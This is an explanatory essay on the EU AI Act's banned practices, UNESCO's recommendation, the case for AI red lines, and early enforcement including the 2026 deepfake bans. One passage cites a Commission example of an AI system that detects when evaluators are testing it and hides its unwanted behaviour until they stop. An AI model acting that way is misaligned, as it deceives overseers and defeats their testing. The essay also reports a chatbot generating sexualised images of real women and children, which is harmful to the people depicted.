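# The EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices as Red Lines, and the Ethics Scholars Who Put Present Harms First

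## What do the EU AI Act and UNESCO prohibit?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates how companies and public bodies may build, sell and use AI systems. Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring, certain kinds of harmful manipulation and most live facial recognition by police in public places. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took a similar position in its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which is not legally binding. Both texts are part of a wider debate about "red lines" for AI. Many AI ethics scholars (researchers in universities, institutes and rights organisations who study the effects of AI systems in use) regard such bans as the right model. Other researchers and campaigners also want red lines for dangerous abilities that AI systems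 may acquire later.

A red line is a prohibition meant to hold regardless of any safeguard or benefit. A rule that hospitals must test diagnostic software before relying on it is not a red line, because it is about how to use the software safely. A use-based red line bans a way of using AI, whether the system is a simple scoring program or the most advanced model. A capability-based red line depends on what a system can do, or does by itself, such as copying itself to other computers without authorisation. Article 5 consists almost entirely of use-based red lines.

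### Article 5 within the AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of Article 5, describe four tiers of risk. Article 5 bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems are lawful but subject to duties such as documentation and human oversight. Systems in the third tier carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act does not regulate the rest, which pose minimal or no risk. The same technology can fall into different tiers depending on its use. Software that reads emotions from faces is banned when an employer uses it on staff, but counts as high-risk when a shop uses it on customers.

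The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, well before most of the Act. With one exception, they cover selling or otherwise supplying a system in the EU, putting it into service and using it, so they bind both the firms that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. In the legal text published by the Council of the European Union, the eight original prohibitions cover, in plain words:

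- Point (a): AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, with significant harm as the actual or likely result.
- Point (b): AI that distorts behaviour, again with significant harm, by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.
- Point (c): social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment.
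- Point (d): AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.
- Point (e): AI that builds or enlarges facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
- Point (f): AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
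- Point (g): AI that sorts individuals by bodily data in order to infer their race, politics, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
- Point (h): live biometric identification at a distance, in publicly accessible spaces, for law enforcement, subject to three exceptions.

The EU added two more prohibitions in July 2026 through an amending regulation. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the reasons for the amendment.

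The scholarly study *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) separates absolute from relative prohibitions within the article. The difference is visible in the wording, where only points (d), (f), (g) and (h) contain exceptions or carve-outs. The other four still depend on conditions, and those for manipulation are demanding.

### Manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities

According to the European Commission, point (a) applies only when four conditions are all met. First, someone must supply the AI system, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must deploy subliminal techniques, which escape conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Third, the techniques must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to decide something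 they would not otherwise have decided. Fourth, that person or someone else must suffer significant harm as a result of the changed behaviour, or such harm must be reasonably likely. A plausible causal chain must connect the technique to the behaviour and the behaviour to the harm.

The ban can apply even if nobody intends this outcome. One of the European Commission's examples is a chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits that pushes some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow the advice and come to serious harm, and took no suitable precautions. The same reasoning covers techniques that a system learns in training. In another of the Commission's examples, a system learns to recognise when evaluators are testing it and suspends its unwanted behaviour until they stop. This is the closest Article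 5 comes to a red line based on capability, although the ban still applies only if significant harm is likely.

The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the European Commission suggests judging its significance by severity, context, scale, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of those affected. Deaths and serious injuries qualify, but bruises and temporary discomfort generally do not, so a plainly manipulative system can fall outside the ban. The Commission also does not treat a system as deploying manipulative techniques if the manipulative behaviour is merely incidental and its maker has taken appropriate measures against significant harms that are reasonably likely. This exception fits awkwardly with the idea of a red line that applies regardless of safeguards.

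Point (b) has the same structure, but its second condition is that the system exploits a vulnerability stemming from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty or belonging to an ethnic minority. Loneliness does not count, since anyone may experience it, though exploiting a lonely person could still breach point (a). Lawmakers also left out the requirement that the system appreciably impair an informed decision. The European Commission explains that children and other vulnerable people already have less capacity to make informed decisions.

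An AI toy that rewards children with virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects would meet the test. So would a system that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty. An algorithm that accidentally disadvantages poor people because its training data is biased does not automatically exploit them. That changes if the provider knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, but takes no corrective action.

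### Social scoring

In everyday use, "social scoring" suggests a government grading its citizens. Point (c) reaches further than governments, but it catches only some kinds of score. The system must evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, on the basis of their social behaviour or of personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts. The output may be a number, a ranking or a label. The score must then lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that meets at least one of two tests:

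- Unrelated context: the bad treatment happens in a social setting unconnected with the one in which the data originated.
- Disproportion: the treatment is unjustified, or out of proportion to the person's behaviour or its gravity.

Treatment only has to leave someone worse off than others to count as "unfavourable", as when an authority selects them for extra inspections. The score need not be the sole cause of that treatment. The ban can still apply when a human official adds further facts, if the AI output plays a sufficiently important role.

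The European Commission gives the case of a welfare agency that uses AI to estimate which recipients of household allowances are committing fraud. The system draws on such things as the nationality of a recipient's spouse, whether the household has an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms and performance at work. Suppose that the agency inspects the people with the highest scores. The test then runs as follows:

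1. The agency is using an AI system, which satisfies the first condition.
2. The system evaluates individuals from their behaviour and personal characteristics. If the records stretch over months or years, the evaluation covers a period of time.
3. High scorers face inspections that other recipients do not, which is unfavourable treatment caused by the score.
4. The data comes from marriage, social life and employment, and has no apparent connection with benefit fraud. The unrelated-context test is met.

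Article 5 therefore bans the practice, and there is no need to ask whether the inspections are also disproportionate.

Point (c) would no longer apply if the agency scored the same recipients and inspected the highest scorers, but used only lawfully collected information that bears on entitlement to the allowance, such as declared income or household size. The data would then come from a related context, checking whether benefits have gone to the right people is a legitimate aim, and an inspection is a proportionate response to a sign of possible fraud. This is in line with Recital 31 in the Act's preamble, which leaves room for lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. Data protection law would still bind the agency, and the disproportion test could bring the practice back under the ban if the agency began cutting off families' allowances over trivial discrepancies.

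The ban on social scoring applies to private bodies as well as public authorities. compliance-kit-ejs.pages.dev's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* wrongly describes it as covering "social scoring by public authorities", perhaps because the European Commission's 2021 proposal had that limit. In the Guidelines, the Commission applies the ban to a life insurer that obtains a customer's spending records from a bank and uses them to raise the premium or refuse a contract. A motor insurer may charge a driver more after a device in the car records speeding, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk. Ordinary credit scoring based on income, expenses and debts also remains lawful if it complies with consumer law.

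### Biometrics

Points (e) to (h) concern biometric data, which comes from measuring a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, way of walking or typing rhythm. Point (e) bans the untargeted collection of facial images for recognition databases, a technique the European Commission compares to a vacuum cleaner. Posting a photograph on social media does not count as consent. Searching the web for a particular suspect or victim is targeted and so falls outside the ban, as does collecting faces to train a program that generates pictures of fictitious people. Databases that companies built before February 2025 also fall outside it unless their owners keep expanding them in this way, though data protection law still applies to them.

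The ban in point (f), on emotions, depends on the place and the kind of data. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track anger in its employees, but the ban does not cover the same analysis of its customers. It protects job applicants and students seeking admission as well as employees and enrolled students. Detecting a pilot's fatigue is lawful because fatigue is a physical state, and analysing the mood of a written text is lawful because text is not biometric data. The European Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly, so an employer cannot rely on it to monitor staff for burnout or general stress.

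Under point (g), a platform may not analyse the faces in users' photographs to guess their political orientation and send them matching campaign messages. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for example to check that training data represents all ethnic groups.

Point (h), the longest and narrowest of the prohibitions, concerns remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their features with a database. Article 5 restricts it only when the identification is live, the space is open to the public and the purpose is law enforcement. Point (h) is also the exception mentioned earlier, because it bans only the use of such systems, so companies may still sell them under the high-risk rules. The ban also does not cover police who run recognition software on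 recordings of a concert afterwards, though other safeguards apply.

Within those limits, the legal text published by the Council of the European Union permits live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
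- locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if the offence carries a maximum prison term of at least four years in the country concerned.

Searching for a shoplifter fits none of these exceptions, so police may not use live identification for it. The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law permitting such use. Police there must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they may begin without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

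### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the agency's 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021, addresses social scoring and mass surveillance in one sentence at the end of a paragraph on proportionality: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The paragraph defines neither term and lists no exceptions.

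This sentence is weaker than a ban, though press reports have often called it one. Its wording is "should not", whereas an earlier part of the same paragraph uses "must not" for AI methods that violate or abuse human rights. More importantly, UNESCO recommends that states apply the whole document "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures they consider appropriate. A government that ignores the sentence faces no sanction under the document. Some of the states that adopted it carry out such surveillance themselves, including China. Human Rights Watch documented in 2019 that police in Xinjiang combine data from cameras, checkpoints and phones in a central system that flags people for investigation.

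| | EU AI Act, Article 5 | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Eight practices with detailed conditions, ten since July 2026 | Social scoring and mass surveillance in general |
| Addressees | Providers and deployers, public and private, including foreign ones whose systems or results reach the EU | Member states first, with guidance for everyone involved in AI |
| Stage | Supply, putting into service and use; research before release is exempt | The whole life of a system, from research to disposal |
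| National security | Exempt | No exemption in the section on scope |
| Force | Binding law | Voluntary |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

UNESCO's sentence covers more than Article 5, which contains no general prohibition of mass surveillance. The AI Act also doesn't apply when an intelligence agency uses live facial recognition purely for national security. But the Act's prohibitions, unlike UNESCO's, are legally binding. The legal scholar Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

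Because the bans carry the highest maximum fine in the Act, the European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret their scope narrowly. The turnover-based figure applies only to companies. Fines for the EU's own institutions are capped at €1.5 million, and each member state decides whether, and how much, its public authorities can be fined. In some countries, the welfare agency in the example above could therefore face no fine for breaking the same rule as a private insurer.

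## Why ban a practice outright instead of regulating it?

Most of the AI Act is based on the assumption that companies and public bodies can make risky software acceptable by testing it, documenting it and keeping a human in charge. Supporters of red lines have to explain why that is not enough for some practices. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an international free-expression organisation, consulted activists in several countries and found three main reasons for bans: some uses violate human rights in ways that no safeguard can repair, some increase the power of companies and states over individuals, and some of the technology does not work as its sellers claim.

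Each argument supports a different kind of rule. Inaccurate software justifies a ban only until the software improves, but if the use itself violates rights, the case for a ban remains however accurate the software becomes. The argument from power applies mainly where one side can't easily refuse the other, as when an employer makes demands of an employee. Emotion recognition, which Article 5 bans at work and in education, is a good test case because campaigners use all three arguments against it.

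### Can software read emotions from faces?

Technology companies have made strong claims for these products. Microsoft's website once described emotions such as anger, contempt and fear as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research behind that assumption for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. A scowl can serve as a sign of anger only if people usually scowl when angry (reliability) and rarely scowl otherwise (specificity), and if both hold across cultures and situations. The review found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that the link is too weak and variable for anyone to tell from a face what a particular person feels.

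In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. Suppose an employer's software detects scowls perfectly and reports each one as anger. If staff are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, the software would catch about 25 of those and miss 75. If staff also scowl in a tenth of the other 900 moments, perhaps because they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, it would wrongly report anger 90 times. Fewer than a quarter of its 115 reports would be correct.

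The design of earlier experiments partly explains why they seemed to show that people everywhere read faces alike. Researchers often asked participants to pick a word for each photograph from a short list of emotions, so participants could not give answers such as "puzzled" or "in pain". Agreement drops when people choose their own words. In a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, 65% of participants called a scowling face angry, but they often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces. Western researchers associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw it as a threat to attack.

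Newer work has not settled the matter. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. By contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 experiment in North America, Europe and Japan, identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, and used 45,231 videos of people's reactions to determine which facial movements make up each one. Faces evidently carry information about feelings, but patterns across thousands of videos do not show that an employer can trust a single reading of one worker. A 2026 validation study, *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation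 Software Kokoro Sensor*, cites earlier tests in which a commercial program recognised happiness and surprise but had more difficulty with anger, disgust, fear and sadness.

This research shows that emotion recognition systems are unreliable for judging individuals from facial movements. It leaves open whether systems that also use voice, posture and context could do better, and some of the psychologists who responded to the 2019 review proposed studying those combinations. Campaigners often make a broader claim than this evidence supports. ARTICLE 19, for example, calls emotion recognition a pseudoscience and holds that such systems "by definition" do not work.

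### Why accuracy is a weak basis for a ban

Campaigners have a practical reason not to rely on error rates. If inaccuracy were the only problem, a testing standard would solve it, and the ban should end once a product passed. Studies found that commercial facial recognition systems made more mistakes with some races and genders, which can lead to wrongful arrests. If a company removed that bias, it would still be selling police a tool for following people through a city, and the tool would now work on everybody. A critic quoted by ARTICLE 19 warns that making these systems more accurate "will ultimately only perfect them as instruments of surveillance".

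In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) separates the problem of error from the problem of coercion. An inaccurate inference harms someone when, for example, an employer rejects an applicant whom software has wrongly labelled emotionally unstable. An accurate inference can harm the same person if the employer uses it to pressure them. Better science helps reduce errors but may make coercion worse.

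Unequal power explains the scope of Article 5's ban on emotion recognition better than inaccuracy does. Customers can usually walk out of a shop, whereas employees and students who refuse monitoring may risk their job or their education. The ban covers offices but not a shop's customers, even though software that reads faces is no more accurate in a shop. The exception for medical and safety purposes would also be odd if lawmakers thought the technology useless. ARTICLE 19 adds that intrusive technologies often reach public authorities after employers have made them seem normal.

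The argument from power does not, by itself, set a limit on what lawmakers should ban. Employers already judge staff through interviews, tests and appraisals, and few people want to ban those. The imbalance also does not depend on biometric data. Horiuchi points out that an employer could obtain the same label of instability from an applicant's writing. In one study he cites, language models' estimates of personality traits from old Facebook posts had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own ratings, which means they accounted for about 8% (0.29 squared) of the variation in those ratings. An applicant rejected because of such a score is no better off than one rejected because of a score based on biometric data.

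The argument from rights is the most general of the three. On this view, a system that infers what employees feel intrudes on their private mental life even when its output is correct, secure and reviewed by a manager. Those safeguards improve how the employer handles the information, but the employer still has it. The argument is strong at work, where consent is doubtful, and much weaker for a patient who asks a doctor to monitor their mood. So it supports banning particular uses of emotion recognition more than banning the technology itself.

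### Harm that better design cannot remove

The digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital turns this reasoning into a general criterion in *Drawing the Line*, published on 3 July 2026 ahead of a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Regulation is the right response to harms that developers can reduce through better design or oversight. Other harms are inherent in a system's purpose, so no safeguard is sufficient and governments should prohibit the system. The organisation puts biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate or exploit people in the second group.

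The criterion works well when everyone agrees on a system's purpose. A recruitment program that undervalues women's CVs has a fault that its developer can try to correct. A program that lowers people's access to housing because of their political posts is doing what its owner wanted. The criterion works less well when the purpose is disputed. Police may say that live facial recognition is meant to find a kidnapped child, while opponents say that it is meant to identify everyone in a public square. Both descriptions can be true, and the criterion provides no way to choose between them.

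Global Partners Digital also argues that red lines create no new obligations. Human rights law already requires restrictions on rights such as privacy to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and red lines "simply apply that same logic to AI". This is a persuasive account of where the bans come from, but a ban goes further than the existing test. Courts usually judge proportionality one deployment at a time, and may approve one and reject the next, whereas a red line prohibits a whole category in advance, including cases that a court might have allowed.

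Lawmakers have practical reasons to ban a practice in advance. ARTICLE 19 found that the public often learns of a surveillance system only after the authorities have installed it, which leaves activists and journalists to discover it and prove the harm. Courts and regulators have ruled against some uses of AI, but each ruling is limited to the facts of the complaint. A lawsuit can also backfire if the court decides that existing law already provides enough protection.

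Supporters of bans often point out that governments regularly prohibit dangerous products. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) note that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after only a few deaths, and that the Food and Drug Administration banned powdered gloves because they posed an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. These examples show that bans are an ordinary part of regulation, but they are weaker support for red lines in the strict sense, because regulators banned the gloves after finding the risk unreasonable, whereas a red line is meant to hold even when someone can show a benefit.

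### Missing children, medical monitoring and other exceptions

The main drawback of a ban is losing that benefit. Live facial recognition might find a missing child within minutes. Biometric monitoring has useful applications too. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* mentions eye tracking that detects sleepiness in truck drivers, and developers hope to detect illness from people's faces, voices or gait. A government that bans a whole technology denies these uses to the people who would have benefited. The obvious answer is to ban the practice and write exceptions for the good uses, as the EU did.

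ARTICLE 19 replies that exceptions "can swallow any rule". In 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban official use of facial recognition. Some US city bans contain exemptions for missing persons, criminal investigations or information that officials receive unintentionally. An exemption for criminal investigations permits the technology where a false match can put someone in prison. A ban's effect then depends largely on who decides that an exemption applies, how much discretion they have and which safeguards follow.

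To find one missing child in a crowd with facial recognition, the police must scan the faces of everyone who passes. They need the cameras, software and database in place beforehand, and all of these remain afterwards. ARTICLE 19 therefore regards this "exceptional" use as mass surveillance in practice, and argues that there are less intrusive ways to search. It wants anyone seeking an exemption to prove that the technology is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would achieve the same aim.

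This reply is much weaker against an exception for medical monitoring. A hospital can monitor a patient who has agreed to it without scanning anyone else, so the exception does not require the infrastructure that the ban is meant to prevent. The risk is that employers will relabel ordinary supervision as health care, but a narrow reading of the exception, like the European Commission's, can prevent much of this. Even for facial recognition, the reply shows that an exception is dangerous but does not show that the lost benefit is worthless. Lawmakers still have to decide whether protecting everyone else from being identified in public justifies making some missing people harder to find.

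Governments also have options short of a permanent ban. A moratorium suspends a use while governments study it, and ARTICLE 19 notes that activists sometimes prefer one because demanding a full ban can be "the end of the conversation" with officials. Horiuchi proposes a presumptive prohibition for specified combinations of features, such as covert or coercive inference, consequential decisions and manipulation, with graded duties for everything else. Both options are more flexible than a red line and therefore less certain. Bans can also be reversed, as some US cities have done.

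### From the Universal Guidelines to Article 5

Campaigners were asking for AI prohibitions well before the EU drafted its law. The Public Voice, a coalition that includes non-governmental organisations, issued the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence on 23 October 2018, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019). The Guidelines were one of the earliest sets of AI red lines. Randolph and Rotenberg explain that the Guidelines prohibited two present uses of AI, secret profiling and social scoring, and included a "Termination Obligation" for systems no longer under human control.

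In the EU, the idea of banning some uses of AI outright first met resistance inside an expert group that the European Commission had set up to write ethics guidelines. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of its 52 members, 23 of whom came from companies. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were asked to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta name four results of Metzinger and Bergmann's workshops: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

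Industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the expression "red lines", and the final text of April 2019 used "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Metzinger (2019) told a panel in March 2019 that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". In his own article, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Ursula Pachl, who represented consumer organisations in the group, likewise blamed industry and named the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

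The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, rather than industry, pushed for one of the deletions. They threatened to leave the group if the draft kept a section warning that AI systems might eventually become independent of humans or develop consciousness. Metzinger thought these outcomes very unlikely but worth including. The final version kept only a footnote. Ethics scholars were therefore already divided over future dangers before the AI Act.

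In June 2019 the same expert group returned to prohibitions, calling for a ban on AI-based scoring of citizens and for limits on mass surveillance, as Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) reported. Of the four items from the workshops, the AI Act prohibited social scoring and, with exceptions for the police, facial identification. It imposed transparency duties for disguised AI and left out autonomous weapons. Metzinger complained in Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021) that the draft law had excluded these weapons in a single sentence, which he attributed to the arms lobby. In the same interview he conceded that industry had one good argument against high ethical standards, namely that research might move to countries with lower ones.

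After the Commission proposed the law in 2021, rights organisations campaigned for a longer list of bans. Their demands included an end to remote biometric identification and categorisation in public spaces, including at borders. The European Parliament met many of these demands in June 2023, when it voted to ban several uses of biometric systems for mass surveillance. Negotiations with the member states' governments then weakened these provisions considerably. ARTICLE 19 concluded in 2024 that even the best-coordinated campaign had not produced real red lines in the AI Act. That is fair for live facial recognition, where the police have exceptions, but too harsh for social scoring, where the final ban is wider than the one the Commission proposed.

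## How well have the EU's bans held up so far?

The EU has kept its eight original bans and added two more. It is harder to tell whether the bans have changed what companies and public authorities do. For the first 18 months, enforcement authorities lacked most of the powers they needed, and in many countries they did not yet exist.

### Dates and authorities

Under Article 113, different chapters of the AI Act started to apply on different dates, so it is easy to misjudge when enforcement began. According to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the chapter on penalties from 2 August 2025. The chapter on market surveillance, which gives authorities the power to investigate AI systems, did not apply before 2 August 2026, except for its article on confidentiality.

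For a year, then, the EU had fines for banned practices but few tools for detecting them. This probably explains why the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first official review of the bans, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. An employer who used emotion recognition on staff in 2025 was breaking the law but had little reason to expect an inspection. The Commission's Guidelines say that people affected by a banned practice may ask a national judge to stop it, so employees could still go to court. Some anonymous compliance websites describe fines from this early period, but these accounts are not reliable unless the authority concerned confirms them.

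Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which investigates and fines, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test high-risk systems. Most missed the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries. One version of the list, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, has eight entries and marks three of them as awaiting final adoption. As of 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, nine countries had named both authorities, 12 had made partial progress and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither.

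That count somewhat understates how ready countries were to enforce the bans, because notifying authorities play no part in enforcing them. Spain counted as incomplete even though its AI supervisory agency has existed since 2023. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). Sources disagree about Denmark. The Future of Life Institute lists a law that named the supervisors in 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August 2026 that the country still had none.

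National delays matter less for the biggest AI products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the Commission's AI Office responsibility for many of them. With some exceptions, the office now supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. It can enter business premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. The AI Office will therefore usually supervise a popular chatbot, while national authorities remain responsible for police cameras and workplace software.

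*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. On 18 November, member states' representatives on the AI Board exchanged experiences with the prohibited practices at a board meeting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the meeting but names no particular case.

Hungary was an early test of the EU's ban on live facial recognition. In March 2025, about six weeks after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law aimed at banning Pride marches and letting police use facial recognition to identify attendees. Attending a forbidden march fits none of the three exceptions in Article 5, so identifying marchers live would break the EU ban. But the EU ban does not stop police from filming the march and running the software afterwards, and people in the crowd cannot tell which is happening.

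Someone with access to the police systems would have to check whether they comply with the bans. The AI Act requires supervisors to be independent and impartial. According to the Future of Life Institute, Hungary chose its Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority. A minister may be reluctant to investigate the government's own police.

### The Commission's first review

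The AI Act instructs the Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans needs to change. The Commission's first report on the question is dated 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. In it, the Commission says that it will consider a new ban only if two conditions are both met:

1. A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and Article 5 does not already cover it.
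2. Other EU laws do not close the gap.

Even then, the Commission cannot add the ban on its own. It can extend the list of high-risk uses through a delegated act, but only the Parliament and the member states' governments can amend Article 5.

The Commission began by asking the member states. At a meeting in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that they had little experience with the bans, which had applied for only three months and which nobody was yet enforcing.

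A public consultation in June and July 2025 then drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans. This is weak evidence of broad satisfaction with the existing list, because the consultation was mainly about high-risk systems and the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question about bans as content with them. Companies sent 150 of the responses, and civil society organisations sent 56.

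Finally, the Commission looked for evidence of actual harm in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database that the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development compiles mostly from news coverage. It contained 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. About 10% involved products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission also removed incidents that the Act's transparency duties would address.

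About 30% of the incidents, or roughly 1,140, remained for closer study. Two thirds of those, about 760, either matched an existing ban or were similar enough for the Commission to consider whether a ban was needed. This is not a count of violations, because many of the incidents happened outside Europe and the database's summaries were often too short to show whether a ban would apply.

The Commission also excluded hypothetical incidents, meaning those that had caused no harm when they were reported. It analyzed only damage that had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur, whereas supporters of preemptive red lines want governments to act before any incident happens.

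The European Commission found one potential gap in the list, concerning sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It left several other practices for further monitoring:

- **Emotion recognition outside work and education.** Several respondents wanted a ban in migration, where the technology counts as high-risk.
- **Companion and mental-health chatbots.** The Commission thinks that the most harmful ones may already fall under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people.
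- **Scams.** The same two bans may apply, but only if the financial harm is significant and a plausible causal link connects it to the AI system.
- **Addictive design and "dark patterns".** These are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The Commission believes that existing bans and consumer law cover the worst cases.
- **Malware.** One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread it, but the Commission considered existing cybersecurity law sufficient for now.

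The reasoning on migration is the least convincing. The Commission saw no immediate need for a ban because it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules fail to protect people, but it could hardly have had such evidence before those rules applied. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act does not ban emotion recognition at borders or subject it to the full high-risk duties.

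### The ban on sexual deepfakes

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. The Commission concluded that the original bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover these apps, because both bans apply only to AI that distorts a person's behaviour. Someone who puts a colleague's photograph into such an app can harm her badly without influencing anything she does.

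The problem became a public scandal in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. Lawmakers were already negotiating the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed two months earlier to simplify the AI Act. They used it to add two bans, and agreed on the text before the Commission published its finding of a gap.

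| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to May 2025 | Period of the incidents that the Commission later reviewed, which included sexual deepfakes |
| June and July 2025 | Respondents to the consultation raise the problem |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| January 2026 | The Grok scandal |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on the Omnibus, including the new bans |
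| 20 May 2026 | The Commission reports a potential gap in Article 5 |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | The Parliament and then the Council approve the text |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the regulation, dated 8 July |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans start to apply |

The ban took effect about 11 months after the scandal, which is fast for EU legislation. The delay was between 18 and 35 months when measured from the incidents in the Commission's data. Almost seven months of that delay came after negotiators had settled the wording. The process might have taken much longer if a suitable bill had not already been under negotiation.

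One new ban, point (ba), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other, point (bb), covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for uses that national law permits, such as criminal investigations and safety testing. Neither ban requires proof of significant harm.

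Both bans treat providers and deployers differently. A provider may not supply a system intended to produce such material. It also may not supply a general-purpose image generator that users can foreseeably and repeatedly get to produce such material without significant technical modification, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this, such as filters or training the model to refuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The AI Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for purely personal reasons, so other laws, including criminal law, apply to a teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate.

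A nudification app is therefore unlawful, whatever its safeguards, unless it can reliably establish that the person shown has consented. For general image generators, the rule depends on both the system's capabilities and its safeguards. This makes it closer to a capability-based rule than most of Article 5, but it is not a strict red line, because adequate safeguards make the system lawful.

### Was the new ban rushed and too broad?

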